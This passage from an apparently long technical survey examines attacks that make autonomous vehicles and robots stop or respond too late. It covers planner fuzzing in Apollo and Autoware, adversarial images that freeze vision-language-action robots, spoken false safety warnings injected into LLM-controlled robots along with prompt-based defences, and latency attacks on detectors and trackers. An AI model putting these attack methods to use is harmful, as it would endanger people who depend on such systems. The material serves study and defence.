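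3. PlanFuzz adds objects of random type, size and position to a scene. If an object breaks its constraint, PlanFuzz moves it to a permitted place, for example from the lane to the verge. It then gives vehicles and pedestrians a lawful speed and path.
4. PlanFuzz runs the planner and scores how close it came to stopping. The score depends on how many branches of the code lie between a comparison and the stop decision, and on how close the two numbers in each comparison are.
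5. PlanFuzz keeps the scenes that came closest, alters and combines them, and repeats the process. A run ends when the planner stops or when the best score has not changed for 100 rounds.

The lane-width flaw shows why the score is useful. With Apollo's 0.4-metre buffers, boxes at both edges of a 2.7-metre lane leave too little room for its 2.11-metre car. Now suppose one box is at the left edge and the other is slightly outside the right edge.

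| Distance of the right-hand box from the lane | Calculated width | Width to spare | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 2.3 m | 0.19 m | Drive |
| 0.3 m | 2.2 m | 0.09 m | Drive |
| 0.2 m | 2.1 m | −0.01 m | Stop |

PlanFuzz measures the shrinking margin, so it keeps moving the box in the same direction. A tool that checked only the decision would find no difference between 0.4 and 0.3 metres and would have to search without guidance. The lane is 2.7 metres wide and empty in every row.

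Wan and colleagues tested how much each part of PlanFuzz contributed. The complete tool took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. Without the score it took 208 seconds, and without the step that moves objects to permitted places it took 165. A general-purpose fuzzer with neither feature found nothing in 24 hours. All these runs began from scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, so the times are a fair comparison of the designs but do not show how long searching an unfamiliar planner would take.

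### Nine flaws in three planners

PlanFuzz found nine flaws in the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Seven were in both versions of Apollo and two were in Autoware.

| Planner and situation | What the attacker adds | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, following a lane | Static objects outside the lane | Fixed 0.4 m buffer | Permanent stop |
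| Apollo, changing lane | A car behind in the same lane | The planner counts the car as being in the target lane | The car never changes lane |
| Apollo, passing a stationary vehicle | Another stationary object in front of that vehicle | The planner treats the two as a traffic queue | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, passing a stationary vehicle | Objects off the road | Programming error in the check for a blocked view | Permanent stop |
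| Apollo, traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Distance threshold too large | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the junction | The planner misjudges where the pedestrian is going | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo, stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | The planner counts them as waiting traffic | Permanent stop |
| Autoware, following a lane | Static objects outside the lane | Fixed 1.2 m buffer | Permanent stop |
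| Autoware, following a lane | Cars in neighbouring lanes | The same buffer, applied to moving cars | Emergency stop |

Eight of the nine flaws can stop the car from reaching its destination. Wan and colleagues checked every result by hand and found no false alarms. They also confirmed that the Apollo flaws remained in version 6.0, the newest at the time.

Several of these flaws come from using a simple measurement in place of a harder judgement. At traffic lights, Apollo's planner checks whether a nearby pedestrian is getting closer to the car. This is true of someone who has finished crossing and is walking along the pavement towards the car, even though they will pass beside it. At a stop sign, the planner waits for everything that arrived earlier to leave, which a parked bicycle never does. Apollo has a time-out for such waits, but it applies only when the planner is waiting for a single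 vehicle or bicycle.

The lane-following flaw affects a much wider range of lanes in Autoware than in Apollo because Autoware uses a larger buffer. In Apollo, it affects only lanes narrower than 2.11 + 0.8 = 2.91 metres. Wan and colleagues calculate that in Autoware it affects single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide, which includes ordinary motorway lanes of about 3.6 metres.

They then ran three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software. The simulated Autoware car stopped about 10 metres short of boxes beside the lane and had not moved after 30 minutes. In a car park, they marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. A person drove a car along the lane to record sensor data, which Autoware's software processed later. The software located both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This shows that real sensor data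 can trigger the flaw, but the software was not controlling the car.

### Fixing a planner without making it reckless

A programmer can correct the faulty check for a blocked view, but the other eight flaws come from settings and rules chosen for safety. Wan and colleagues warn that simply shrinking the buffers could cause collisions. They suggest a buffer that varies with speed, because a slower car needs less room. If Apollo slowed to walking pace and used a buffer of 0.2 metres, the two boxes would leave 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3 metres, enough to pass. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. The car would then need a safe way to respond to a detection, because stopping every time would give the attacker the same result.

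PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, recordings of normal driving, and people who can write the norms and mark the stop decisions. Someone who knew the software well did the marking in less than an hour, with under 50 lines of code. The tool finds examples of a flaw but does not map every arrangement that triggers it, and it cannot prove that a planner has no flaws left. The results cover two open-source systems and do not show how often the same mistakes occur in the planners of commercial robotaxis, whose code is private.

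*Natural Adversaries* (2024) addresses some of these limits. Its attacker needs no source code, can observe only the driving system's outputs, and moves bins, billboards and greenery within the rules of road design. However, the paper looks for arrangements that make the car misperceive its surroundings and break a traffic law, not ones that make it stop without need.

Attackers can also disrupt the planner by attacking the stages that feed it. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) altered the inputs of a model that predicts where other vehicles will go. The false prediction made an automated car plan an abrupt stop while following another vehicle, which could lead to a rear-end collision on a freeway. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes printed patches that made drones crash into real objects, veer off course, or freeze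 in front of objects that did not exist.

*SafePlanner* (2026) reports that Apollo can still stop permanently, even without an attacker. The planner represents a stop sign as a virtual wall. Once the car has met the sign's requirements, the planner can ignore the wall, but only while it is in stop-sign mode. If a lane change fails near the sign, the car calculates a new route and clears its planning history. It then switches to lane-following mode, where nothing can remove the wall, so the car remains stopped permanently.

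Replacing a wasteful planner with a better one can reduce both collisions and delays. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) adjusts the planner's level of caution to the situation instead of keeping it fixed, much as Wan and colleagues had proposed. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports a planner that had fewer collisions and delays than a standard one and failed about 11 times in 130,000 simulated drives. These simulations involved one other vehicle and nobody trying to exploit the planner's caution, so they do not show that the improvement would hold under attack.

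### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group opposed an expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reports that the group called the campaign the "Week of Cone" and timed it for the state regulator's hearing on 13 July.

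A reporter from Mission Local (2023) watched the group stop three cars in one evening. On its best night that week, the group stopped about ten, some more than once. A stopped car flashed its lights and waited until somebody removed the cone, and the group said company staff could arrive within ten minutes. Members tried not to stop cars that were carrying passengers, at bus stops or in the middle of intersections, but they approached at least one car with a woman inside because its windows were dark.

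Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why the cars stopped. The protesters thought the software treated a cone as a sign of an emergency. Waymo told Mission Local that this understanding was incorrect, and called the protest vandalism. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, neither company answered questions about the cause. KQED also interviewed Ziwen Wan, the lead researcher on PlanFuzz, who said developers make such software very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. His research used open-source software, so it does not explain why these cars stopped.

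The protest only partly fits the definition of semantic denial of service. The attackers needed no technical knowledge, and the cars' computers apparently kept working. But PlanFuzz assumes an attacker who does not touch the car or obstruct its path. Stopping may well have been the right decision, because a cone on the bonnet might cover a sensor or fall off into traffic. A human driver would also have stopped, but would then have removed the cone and driven on. The driverless car needed help to do that, so the loss of service came mostly from slow recovery.

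The loss was a tiny share of the fleet's time. KQED gives about 100 Waymo cars in use at any time and 300 Cruise cars at night. If ten of those 400 cars each lost half an hour during an eight-hour night, the fleet lost about 0.16 per cent of its service. This is consistent with Cruise's statement to Taylor that the protest had little effect on its fleet. The city's transport agency worried about stopped vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews and public transport, which the percentage does not measure. It said it did not endorse any action that might increase the number of disabled cars.

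The campaign did not achieve its political aim. In August the regulator voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

### Freezing a robot with an altered picture

An attacker can cause inaction more directly in robots controlled by vision-language-action models. These models output movements as a series of tokens, the small units of text or data that a language model produces. Some tokens mean "the sequence is finished" or "do nothing". If an attacker can make the model produce one of these at every step, the robot stays still whatever its user asks.

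Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, searched for pictures that have this effect. Their attacker has full access to the model and can change the camera image, but does not know which instruction the user will give. The search therefore alternates between two tasks. It rewrites a set of sample instructions to make them as resistant to freezing as possible, then alters the picture until it freezes the model on those instructions too. In symbols, it solves

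minimise over x′ [maximise over p L(x′, p)], with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and p a wording of the instructions. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to freeze. The main tests allowed each colour value to change by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

The altered pictures froze the models in 76.2 per cent of cases on average. The table compares this rate with those for random noise and for a simpler attack that used equally varied instructions but did not rewrite them during the search.

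| Model | Random noise | Simpler attack | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| π₀ | 0.0% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

Most of the effect came from preparing the picture against many instructions at once. With a single sample instruction, the attack on SpatialVLA succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. The rewriting added about five percentage points on average.

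Wang, Li and colleagues argue that freezing a robot is a more stable attack than making it move wrongly. When an arm moves, its camera view often changes, and an alteration designed for the old view may stop working. A frozen robot keeps the same view, so the alteration keeps working. A still robot can also look as if it has finished or is waiting for orders, which could delay help. Stopping is a nuisance when the robot is tidying a table, but could endanger the patient during surgery.

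However, even an attacker with a copy of the model must control the exact pixel values that reach it, which usually requires access to the camera or its connection. All the tests used simulated tabletop tasks, and none showed that a printed object in front of a real camera would freeze a robot under changing light.

### False safety warnings

An attacker who can speak to a robot may not need any of that access. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, studied robots that turn nearby speech into text and pass it to a language model, which chooses the next action. An attacker can play a false safety warning of a few words through a loudspeaker. The speech software transcribes it accurately, and the model responds as it should to a real warning.

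Their April 2026 study tested four models: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. For each decision, the model received a realistic computer-generated picture of a home, a task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech. It then chose from about 25 actions, such as picking something up, alerting a person or stopping. No robot carried out the chosen actions.

Steinberg and Gal compared seven versions of the model's standing instructions, an ordinary one with no defence and six that told the model how to treat warnings. They counted hard stops separately from a wider measure of disruption, which also included false alerts to people and replies in which the model acknowledged the warning without continuing its task. The table gives results for the five most effective warnings. Qwen has its own column because it behaved differently from the others.

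| Instruction about warnings | Hard stops, all four models | Any disruption, Qwen | Any disruption, average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 96% | 64% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 58% | 100% | 59% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 86% | 38% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, without a hard stop | 24% | 100% | 37% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 100% | 23% |
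| Ignore warnings from the audio channel | 12% | 98% | 22% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9% | 87% | 25% |

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. This describes Qwen well, which, when told to ignore audio, made a hard stop in only 10 per cent of trials but responded with acknowledgements or alerts in another 88 per cent. The conclusion is too strong for the other three models, because the same instruction cut their total disruption by about two thirds. Some of Qwen's result is also unrelated to the attack. The paper puts the attack's net effect under that instruction at 31.5 percentage points, which implies that Qwen failed to advance its task in about two thirds of trials without a warning.

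The attack worked better in longer conversations. Over four turns with no defence, Qwen's rate of hard stops rose from 28 to 87 per cent and InternVL's from 18 to 78 per cent. The instruction to ignore audio still prevented most hard stops, but disruption ranged from 31 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for InternVL. A defence that works for a single decision may therefore become less effective as the robot's earlier replies about safety accumulate in the conversation.

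Instructing the models to ignore audio also makes the robot harder to stop for everyone, including somebody whose hand is about to be crushed. Under that instruction, all four models responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6 per cent.

Wording alone cannot solve this, because if a true warning and a false one give the model the same words and the same picture, its probability of stopping must be the same for both. The model can do better only when it has other evidence. Steinberg and Gal found signs of this. Claims about hazards that a camera would show, such as a spill on the floor, rarely caused a hard stop, while a claim about a fault inside the motor did so several times as often.

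Requiring more warnings does not provide good evidence either, because one attacker can supply them all. In the main comparison, two or three different warnings caused between 1.0 and 2.7 times as many hard stops as the same warning repeated. (The paper elsewhere gives a range of two to eight times.) Steinberg and Gal suspect that the models treat different warnings as independent confirmation, as a plant's voting system treats signals from separate sensors, but warnings from one loudspeaker are not independent. The rule that requires three warnings in five seconds is also weak because an attacker can easily repeat a warning through a loudspeaker, while a frightened bystander may have time to shout only once.

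Safety training does not seem to be the main cause. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen without the internal features linked to refusing harmful requests. It stopped in 14.5 per cent of trials, compared with 13.8 per cent for the ordinary version, and was much less stable when nobody attacked it. The result comes from one model, but it suggests that the weakness comes from following instructions in general.

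### A channel that strangers can use

Steinberg and Gal recommend changing the robot's design instead of its instructions. They would treat audio as untrusted, keep it separate from the operator's commands, and authenticate speakers before their words reach the model. Hardware interlocks or a separate safety program would make the critical decisions that the language model now makes alone. Steinberg and Gal did not build or test such a system.

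One of their comparisons gives weak support for separation. Across all warnings and defences combined, warnings caused hard stops in 2 to 4 per cent of trials when the operator's commands came as text and only background speech came through the microphone, against 5 to 14 per cent when everything came as audio. The support is weak because the paper describes the arrangement in two ways. Its methods section leaves the false warning in the audio transcript, while its discussion places it in the operator's text message.

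If a robot authenticates commands by obeying only registered voices, it will ignore true warnings from bystanders. For example, a visitor might be the only person to notice that the robot is about to tip a hot pan onto a child, but the robot would not stop when the visitor shouted. Voice recognition can identify the speaker but cannot establish whether the warning is true, and a registered owner can also be mistaken.

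The instruction to act only on registered voices had little effect in the experiment because the model received only text and could not check voices. A working voice check would block more false warnings, but it would block the visitor's true warning just as reliably.

Anybody in a factory can press a machine's emergency stop button without a password, but restarting the machine takes a deliberate act by somebody responsible for it. An attacker can press the button too, but the need to do it in person, where other people can see who did it, provides some protection. A home robot could follow the same principle by letting anybody interrupt a movement but only registered users give it tasks.

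If anyone can interrupt the robot, each pause has to be short, or an attacker could use a loudspeaker to keep it still all day. During the pause, sensors that do not depend on the language model could check for a person within reach, unusual force on the arm or an overheating motor. If they found nothing, the robot could continue slowly. If each pause lasts h seconds and a false warning comes every g seconds, the robot loses a fraction h/g of its time. With a five-second pause, it loses 8 per cent if the attacker speaks once a minute and 50 per cent if every ten seconds.

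The designer could make the robot ignore warnings after several false ones, but then an attacker could send enough false warnings that the robot ignores a real one. Calling a person to find the loudspeaker is safer, though it takes time and adds to the false alerts. No setting removes the conflict completely, because any rule that lets an unknown bystander stop the robot also lets an unknown attacker stop it, at least briefly.

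A short pause also has to be harmless. It usually is for an arm sorting parcels, but a robot helping somebody out of a bath may have to finish the movement or gently lower the person before stopping.

Authentication can still help if it applies to the equipment instead of the speaker. Steinberg and Gal consider a compromised cloud transcription service the most scalable route for an attacker, because one service may supply text to many robots. If each robot processed urgent speech itself, or could verify that a transcript came unaltered from its own microphone, the visitor could still shout and be heard, but an attacker would need a loudspeaker near every robot.

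## Making a model answer too late

A latency attack uses an input that takes the model much longer than usual to process, whereas a false safety warning stops a robot without adding to its computer's workload.

Flooding a network also delays answers, but it takes a large volume of messages. Operators can defend against it by limiting the number and size of each sender's requests. Gu and colleagues point out that a latency attack can stay within both limits, because one input of ordinary size may be enough. They compare it with attacks on conventional software in which a short, valid piece of text makes a search routine take an enormous number of steps.

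### Sponge examples

The idea goes back to 2020, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises their results. With full access to a language model, they raised its energy use and response time about 30-fold. Without access to the inner workings of a commercial translation service, they used a single input to raise its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

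A sponge example can make a model read and write more tokens, which accounts for most of the effect on language models. It can also reduce the number of zeros in the network's internal calculations, so chips that save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero lose that saving.

Sponge examples affect image classifiers much less. The later SkipSponge study, cited by Gu and colleagues, found that they raised the energy use of image classifiers by at most about 3 per cent, and could not reproduce the original results. Without access to the model, the search for a sponge example can also take prohibitively long, partly because the target answers more slowly as the search succeeds (*Energy-Latency Attacks*, 2025).

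### Boxes, tracks and tokens

Object detectors give an attacker more opportunity to cause delay than classifiers do. A typical detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and then removes the duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. *Overload* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) divides this step into four tasks: discarding low-confidence boxes, sorting the rest, calculating how much each pair overlaps, and deleting the duplicates. With n boxes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 boxes give 4,950 pairs and 20,000 boxes give about 200 million.

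The attack alters a picture so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes where there are no objects. With one small detector, over 90 per cent of the altered pictures produced more than 20,000 false objects. On a Jetson NX, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, the time per picture rose about 13-fold, from 16.4 to roughly 213 milliseconds.

An attacker can also target the tracker, which compares every existing track with every new detection, so M tracks and N detections require M × N comparisons. The tracker keeps the track of a lost object for a while in case the object reappears. *SlowTrack* exploits this with false objects that vanish and then return before the tracker deletes their tracks. If the detector passes on at most 500 boxes per picture and the tracker keeps lost objects for 30 pictures, the number of tracks could in theory approach 15,000.

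A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end, so an attacker can delay its answer by postponing that token. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on machine translation in which changing a single character or token raised the processing time by between 85 and 3,153 per cent. This was possible because the models' settings allowed answers far longer than a normal translation. Of 1,455 public models, 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens. The same weakness affects cars whose planner is a language model that also takes images. In one experiment, researchers used training data to make such a planner write abnormally long answers whenever a certain kind of reflection appeared in the camera image.

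Some of these attacks leave the prediction intact. Phantom Sponges, an earlier attack on non-maximum suppression, adds false boxes while preserving the real ones.

SlowTrack, by contrast, can violate integrity as well as availability. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with no limit on how visible the changes to the picture could be. Under attack, the tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real objects, up from 3,860, and reported 189,508 objects that did not exist.

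### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

A stage can become hundreds of times slower without making the whole system late. Suppose a pipeline normally takes time T, and one stage accounts for a share f of it. If an attack makes that stage take A times as long and changes nothing else, the total time becomes

(1 − f)T + AfT = T[1 + f(A − 1)].

The whole pipeline therefore slows by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1). It misses a deadline D only if this new total exceeds D, which means

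A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

Gu and colleagues use these formulas to interpret SlowTrack, which slowed tracking by an average of 453.8 times and the whole pipeline by 28.4 times. Those figures imply that f = 27.4/452.8, or about 0.06. If the deadline is twice the normal time, so that D/T is 2, the tracker has to become about 17.5 times slower before the pipeline misses it. Making the tracker ten times slower would cause no missed deadlines at all. (SlowTrack defines both of its figures as increases over the normal time, so the true factors are one higher and the threshold is about 17.0.)

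The pipelines differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table repeats the calculation for the four pipelines that SlowTrack tested, again with a deadline of twice the normal time. It uses SlowTrack's results for one dataset and one graphics card. The shares are upper estimates because the calculation attributes the whole delay to tracking.

| Tracker | Tracking's share of normal time | Slowdown needed to miss the deadline | Slowdown under attack | Added delay | Distance travelled at 30 km/h |
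|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 23% | 5.4 times | 227 times | 1.06 s | 8.8 m |
| FairMOT | 14% | 8.3 times | 281 times | 1.69 s | 14.1 m |
| ByteTrack | 6% | 18.8 times | 170 times | 0.56 s | 4.7 m |
| BoT-SORT | 43% | 3.3 times | 60 times | 3.95 s | 32.9 m |

BoT-SORT's tracking stage slowed down least but gave the longest delay, because tracking already took up much of its time.

The car on the narrow road had 1.2 seconds of slack, enough time to travel 10 metres. The added delay would exceed that with FairMOT and BoT-SORT, but seems to stay within it with SORT and ByteTrack. If the computer handles one picture at a time, though, the delay can count twice. When a pedestrian steps out just after the camera has taken a picture, the computer has to finish processing that picture before it can start on one that shows the pedestrian. The added delay can then reach 2.1 seconds with SORT and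 1.1 seconds with ByteTrack. ByteTrack would also exceed the slack if it needed even one more picture to confirm the new object.

Gu and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in the share of missed deadlines in percentage points. A ratio is misleading because a well-designed system misses almost no deadlines in normal operation. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent is tenfold but may not matter, and the ratio is undefined for a rise from zero to 50 per cent. They also suggest reporting tardiness (how long after the deadline a result arrives) and the longest run of consecutive misses. Consecutive late results matter for the same reason as consecutive lost signals, since nine in a row can take a control loop out of its safe set when nine scattered ones do not.

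### Six conditions

The formula contains only some of what decides whether a slow model becomes a failed system. Gu and colleagues list six conditions:

- The slow stage must take up enough of the total time. In one attack, the number of candidate boxes rose about 188-fold but the total time only 2.7-fold.
- The attacker must be able to create enough extra work to use up the slack. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacked trackers behind detectors that don't use non-maximum suppression. With changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, the pipeline slowed down but met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 steps, it could miss all of them.
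- Existing limits must not cut the extra work short. A time-out or cap turns delay into missing output, which can be just as harmful. Under attack, one pipeline with such protections had to either discard 96.7 per cent of its data or slow from 0.578 inputs per second to 0.006.
- The effect lasts longer if work accumulates, as false tracks do from one picture to the next.
- The delay can spread to other users if they share a resource. In one experiment, altered pictures made small devices send almost all their inputs to a shared cloud computer. Demand on it only about doubled, but the slowest answers to innocent users took between 2 and 13 times as long.
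- The system's fallback policy decides what happens when a result is late.

The fallback policy matters most for safety. If the car on the narrow road keeps its speed until the next result arrives, any added delay of more than 1.2 seconds causes a collision. If a separate watchdog instead starts braking whenever a result is 0.3 seconds overdue, the car stops safely about seven metres short of the pedestrian, however long the attacker delays the result.

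The watchdog also makes it easier for an attacker to force a needless stop, because 0.3 seconds of extra delay is now enough. The car could instead slow down as its results arrive later, since at 20 kilometres per hour it has about 2.6 seconds of slack. Either response has to run on hardware that the attack can't slow down, or it will be late too.

### Simulated crashes

SlowTrack's crash rates come from Apollo running in a simulator called LGSVL. In one scenario another vehicle changes lane, and the other takes place at a junction with a stop sign. With four pipelines and ten runs of each scenario, each attack had 80 runs. SlowTrack caused a crash in 76 of them, or 95 per cent. Phantom Sponges caused one in 20 per cent and Overload in 41 per cent, an average of about 30 per cent for these earlier attacks on detection alone. The car never crashed without an attack. (SlowTrack's introduction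 gives its own rate as 70 per cent, which does not match its table.)

The researchers measured the delays separately on a graphics card and then added them to Apollo's perception, so the simulated car never processed any altered pictures. The crash rates therefore show what such delays would do to that car, but not whether an attacker at the roadside could cause them.

The average delay does not fully explain the crash rates either. When Overload raised BoT-SORT's processing time to about 3.2 seconds, half the runs ended in a crash. When SlowTrack raised ByteTrack's processing time to only 0.6 seconds, 85 per cent did. Something else must have affected the crash rate, perhaps the way the researchers modelled the delays.

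### Tests of the published attacks

The strongest doubts concern attacks on non-maximum suppression. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) used a framework called EVADE to test four published attacks across 15 YOLO object detectors, seven hardware platforms and three datasets. They concluded that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form.

The attacks did not transfer between versions of YOLO, or even between different sizes of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector a car uses. Two of the attacks each use a single pattern meant to work on any picture, but these patterns failed when the researchers changed the dataset, even from one set of driving scenes to another. Each of three defences also removed all four attacks' effect on the number of boxes the detector reported.

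EVADE reached its conclusion about hardware by timing non-maximum suppression on each platform with artificial sets of boxes and comparing the times with the delays that various applications can tolerate. On a graphics processor, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to exceed limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the result depended on the detector. YOLOv5 can propose up to 25,000 boxes, enough to cause a two-second delay, while YOLOv8 stops at 8,000 and stays under half a second. Overload's 213 milliseconds on the Jetson NX would exceed the 100-millisecond limit but not the 500-millisecond one.

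EVADE covers one family of detectors and does not test attacks on trackers, so it provides little evidence about SlowTrack, whose own results also suggest that attacking the detector alone is usually too weak to cause a crash. EVADE also omits an attack that uses a projector, because its code was not public. It argues that this attack shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges but does not test this.

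Most of the physical evidence comes from projector attacks. *SlowPerception* projected patterns into driving scenes, filmed them from the viewpoint of a moving car, and ran the videos through several perception systems. Processing took 2.5 seconds on average, long enough for a car to travel 21 metres at 30 kilometres per hour, and the trackers held an average of 1,918 tracks. Editing the images directly caused longer delays. Gu and colleagues report that the projector attack missing from EVADE caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. They also describe an attack on cars that share sensor data, in which false messages delayed each result by more than three seconds. That attack succeeded every time on a real vehicle testbed.

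These experiments show that light or radio messages can cause long delays in real equipment, which readers might doubt from EVADE's results alone. None was a full road test. A projector needs power, a suitable surface and ambient light dim enough for its pattern to stay visible, so a person on foot with printed covers for cardboard boxes could not simply repeat the attack. SlowTrack tested a printed-style patch only in edited pictures and says it is still unclear whether its attack would work in the physical world.

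### Limiting the work

Gu and colleagues propose a work budget, a fixed limit on how many boxes, tracks or tokens a computationally intensive stage may process. The system can enforce this limit without recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by making the input look harmless.

A limit on the number of boxes has to apply before the detector compares them to remove duplicates. If the detector first keeps only the 1,000 most confident boxes, it compares at most 499,500 pairs. If it compares all 20,000 boxes and then keeps ten results, it still performs about 200 million comparisons. One of EVADE's three defences applied the limit after the comparisons, reducing the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10. The number of boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8, but this does not show that the detector ran any faster.

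Limiting the number of boxes passed to the next stage reduces that stage's work. A tracker that receives ten boxes per picture and remembers lost objects for 30 pictures can hold only about 300 tracks. But with that limit, a car at a crossing with 25 pedestrians would miss at least 15 of them. For a language model, a limit on answer length also reduces the model's own work, because the model does that work as it writes each token. But the limit may cut off a long, legitimate answer.

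A developer can also train the detector to propose fewer false boxes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, used this method to raise the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small vehicle computer. Such training makes delays less likely but does not guarantee a maximum delay.

### TrackShield

TrackShield places its limits inside the tracker, where SlowTrack's extra work accumulates. Before each round of matching, it caps the number of tracks and detections that the tracker may compare. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues set these caps just above what 99 per cent of ordinary pictures require. In their main test, the tracker could make at most 564 comparisons per picture, whereas comparing 1,678 tracks with 500 detections would have taken about 840,000. When the workload looks abnormal, TrackShield also limits how many new tracks can start and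 deletes tracks that are young or poorly matched.

They tested it on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful vehicle computer, with a deadline of 50 milliseconds for the whole pipeline.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limits on new tracks and deletion only | 365.0 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
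| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

The row for caps alone tests the deadline formula. The reported slowdowns imply that the pipeline normally takes about 40 milliseconds, of which tracking takes 3.3, or 8 per cent. According to the formula, tracking could take about four times as long, or 13 milliseconds, before the pipeline missed its deadline. With caps alone, tracking took 12.6 milliseconds, yet the pipeline missed most of its deadlines. The formula assumes that the other stages take their normal time, but the attack had slowed them by roughly three milliseconds. When tracking is this close to its limit, even a small slowdown in the other stages can make the pipeline miss its deadline.

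The caps also protect only the stage that follows them. Before the caps apply, another tracker, a version of BoT-SORT, runs a neural network on every detection to recognise objects by appearance. TrackShield reduced this tracker's time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds, and the neural network took up nearly all the remaining time.

In ordinary use, TrackShield adds only about a millisecond per picture and lowers a standard score for tracking accuracy slightly, from 57.57 to 56.51. In the 400 pictures that the researchers scored, the tracker missed 147 more of the 12,075 real objects than it did without the defence. At a more sensitive setting, TrackShield flagged almost every ordinary picture as an attack and kept deleting new tracks, and the tracker missed 82 per cent of the real objects.

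Under attack, the defended tracker met every deadline but missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real objects, compared with 8,263 without the defence. TrackShield removed nearly all the false objects but did not recover the real ones. A planner relying on this output would treat the road as clear and drive on, so the car could still hit the pedestrian.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues argue that timely output, even if it is poor, gives the rest of the system a chance to respond. The system can do so only if the tracker flags its output to the planner as unreliable. A cap taking effect could serve as the warning, since at least one did in every attacked picture. But at least one also took effect in 11.2 per cent of ordinary pictures, so a car that stopped each time would hardly move. A planner could wait for several warnings in a row before slowing down or pulling over, as long as the wait was shorter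 than its slack.
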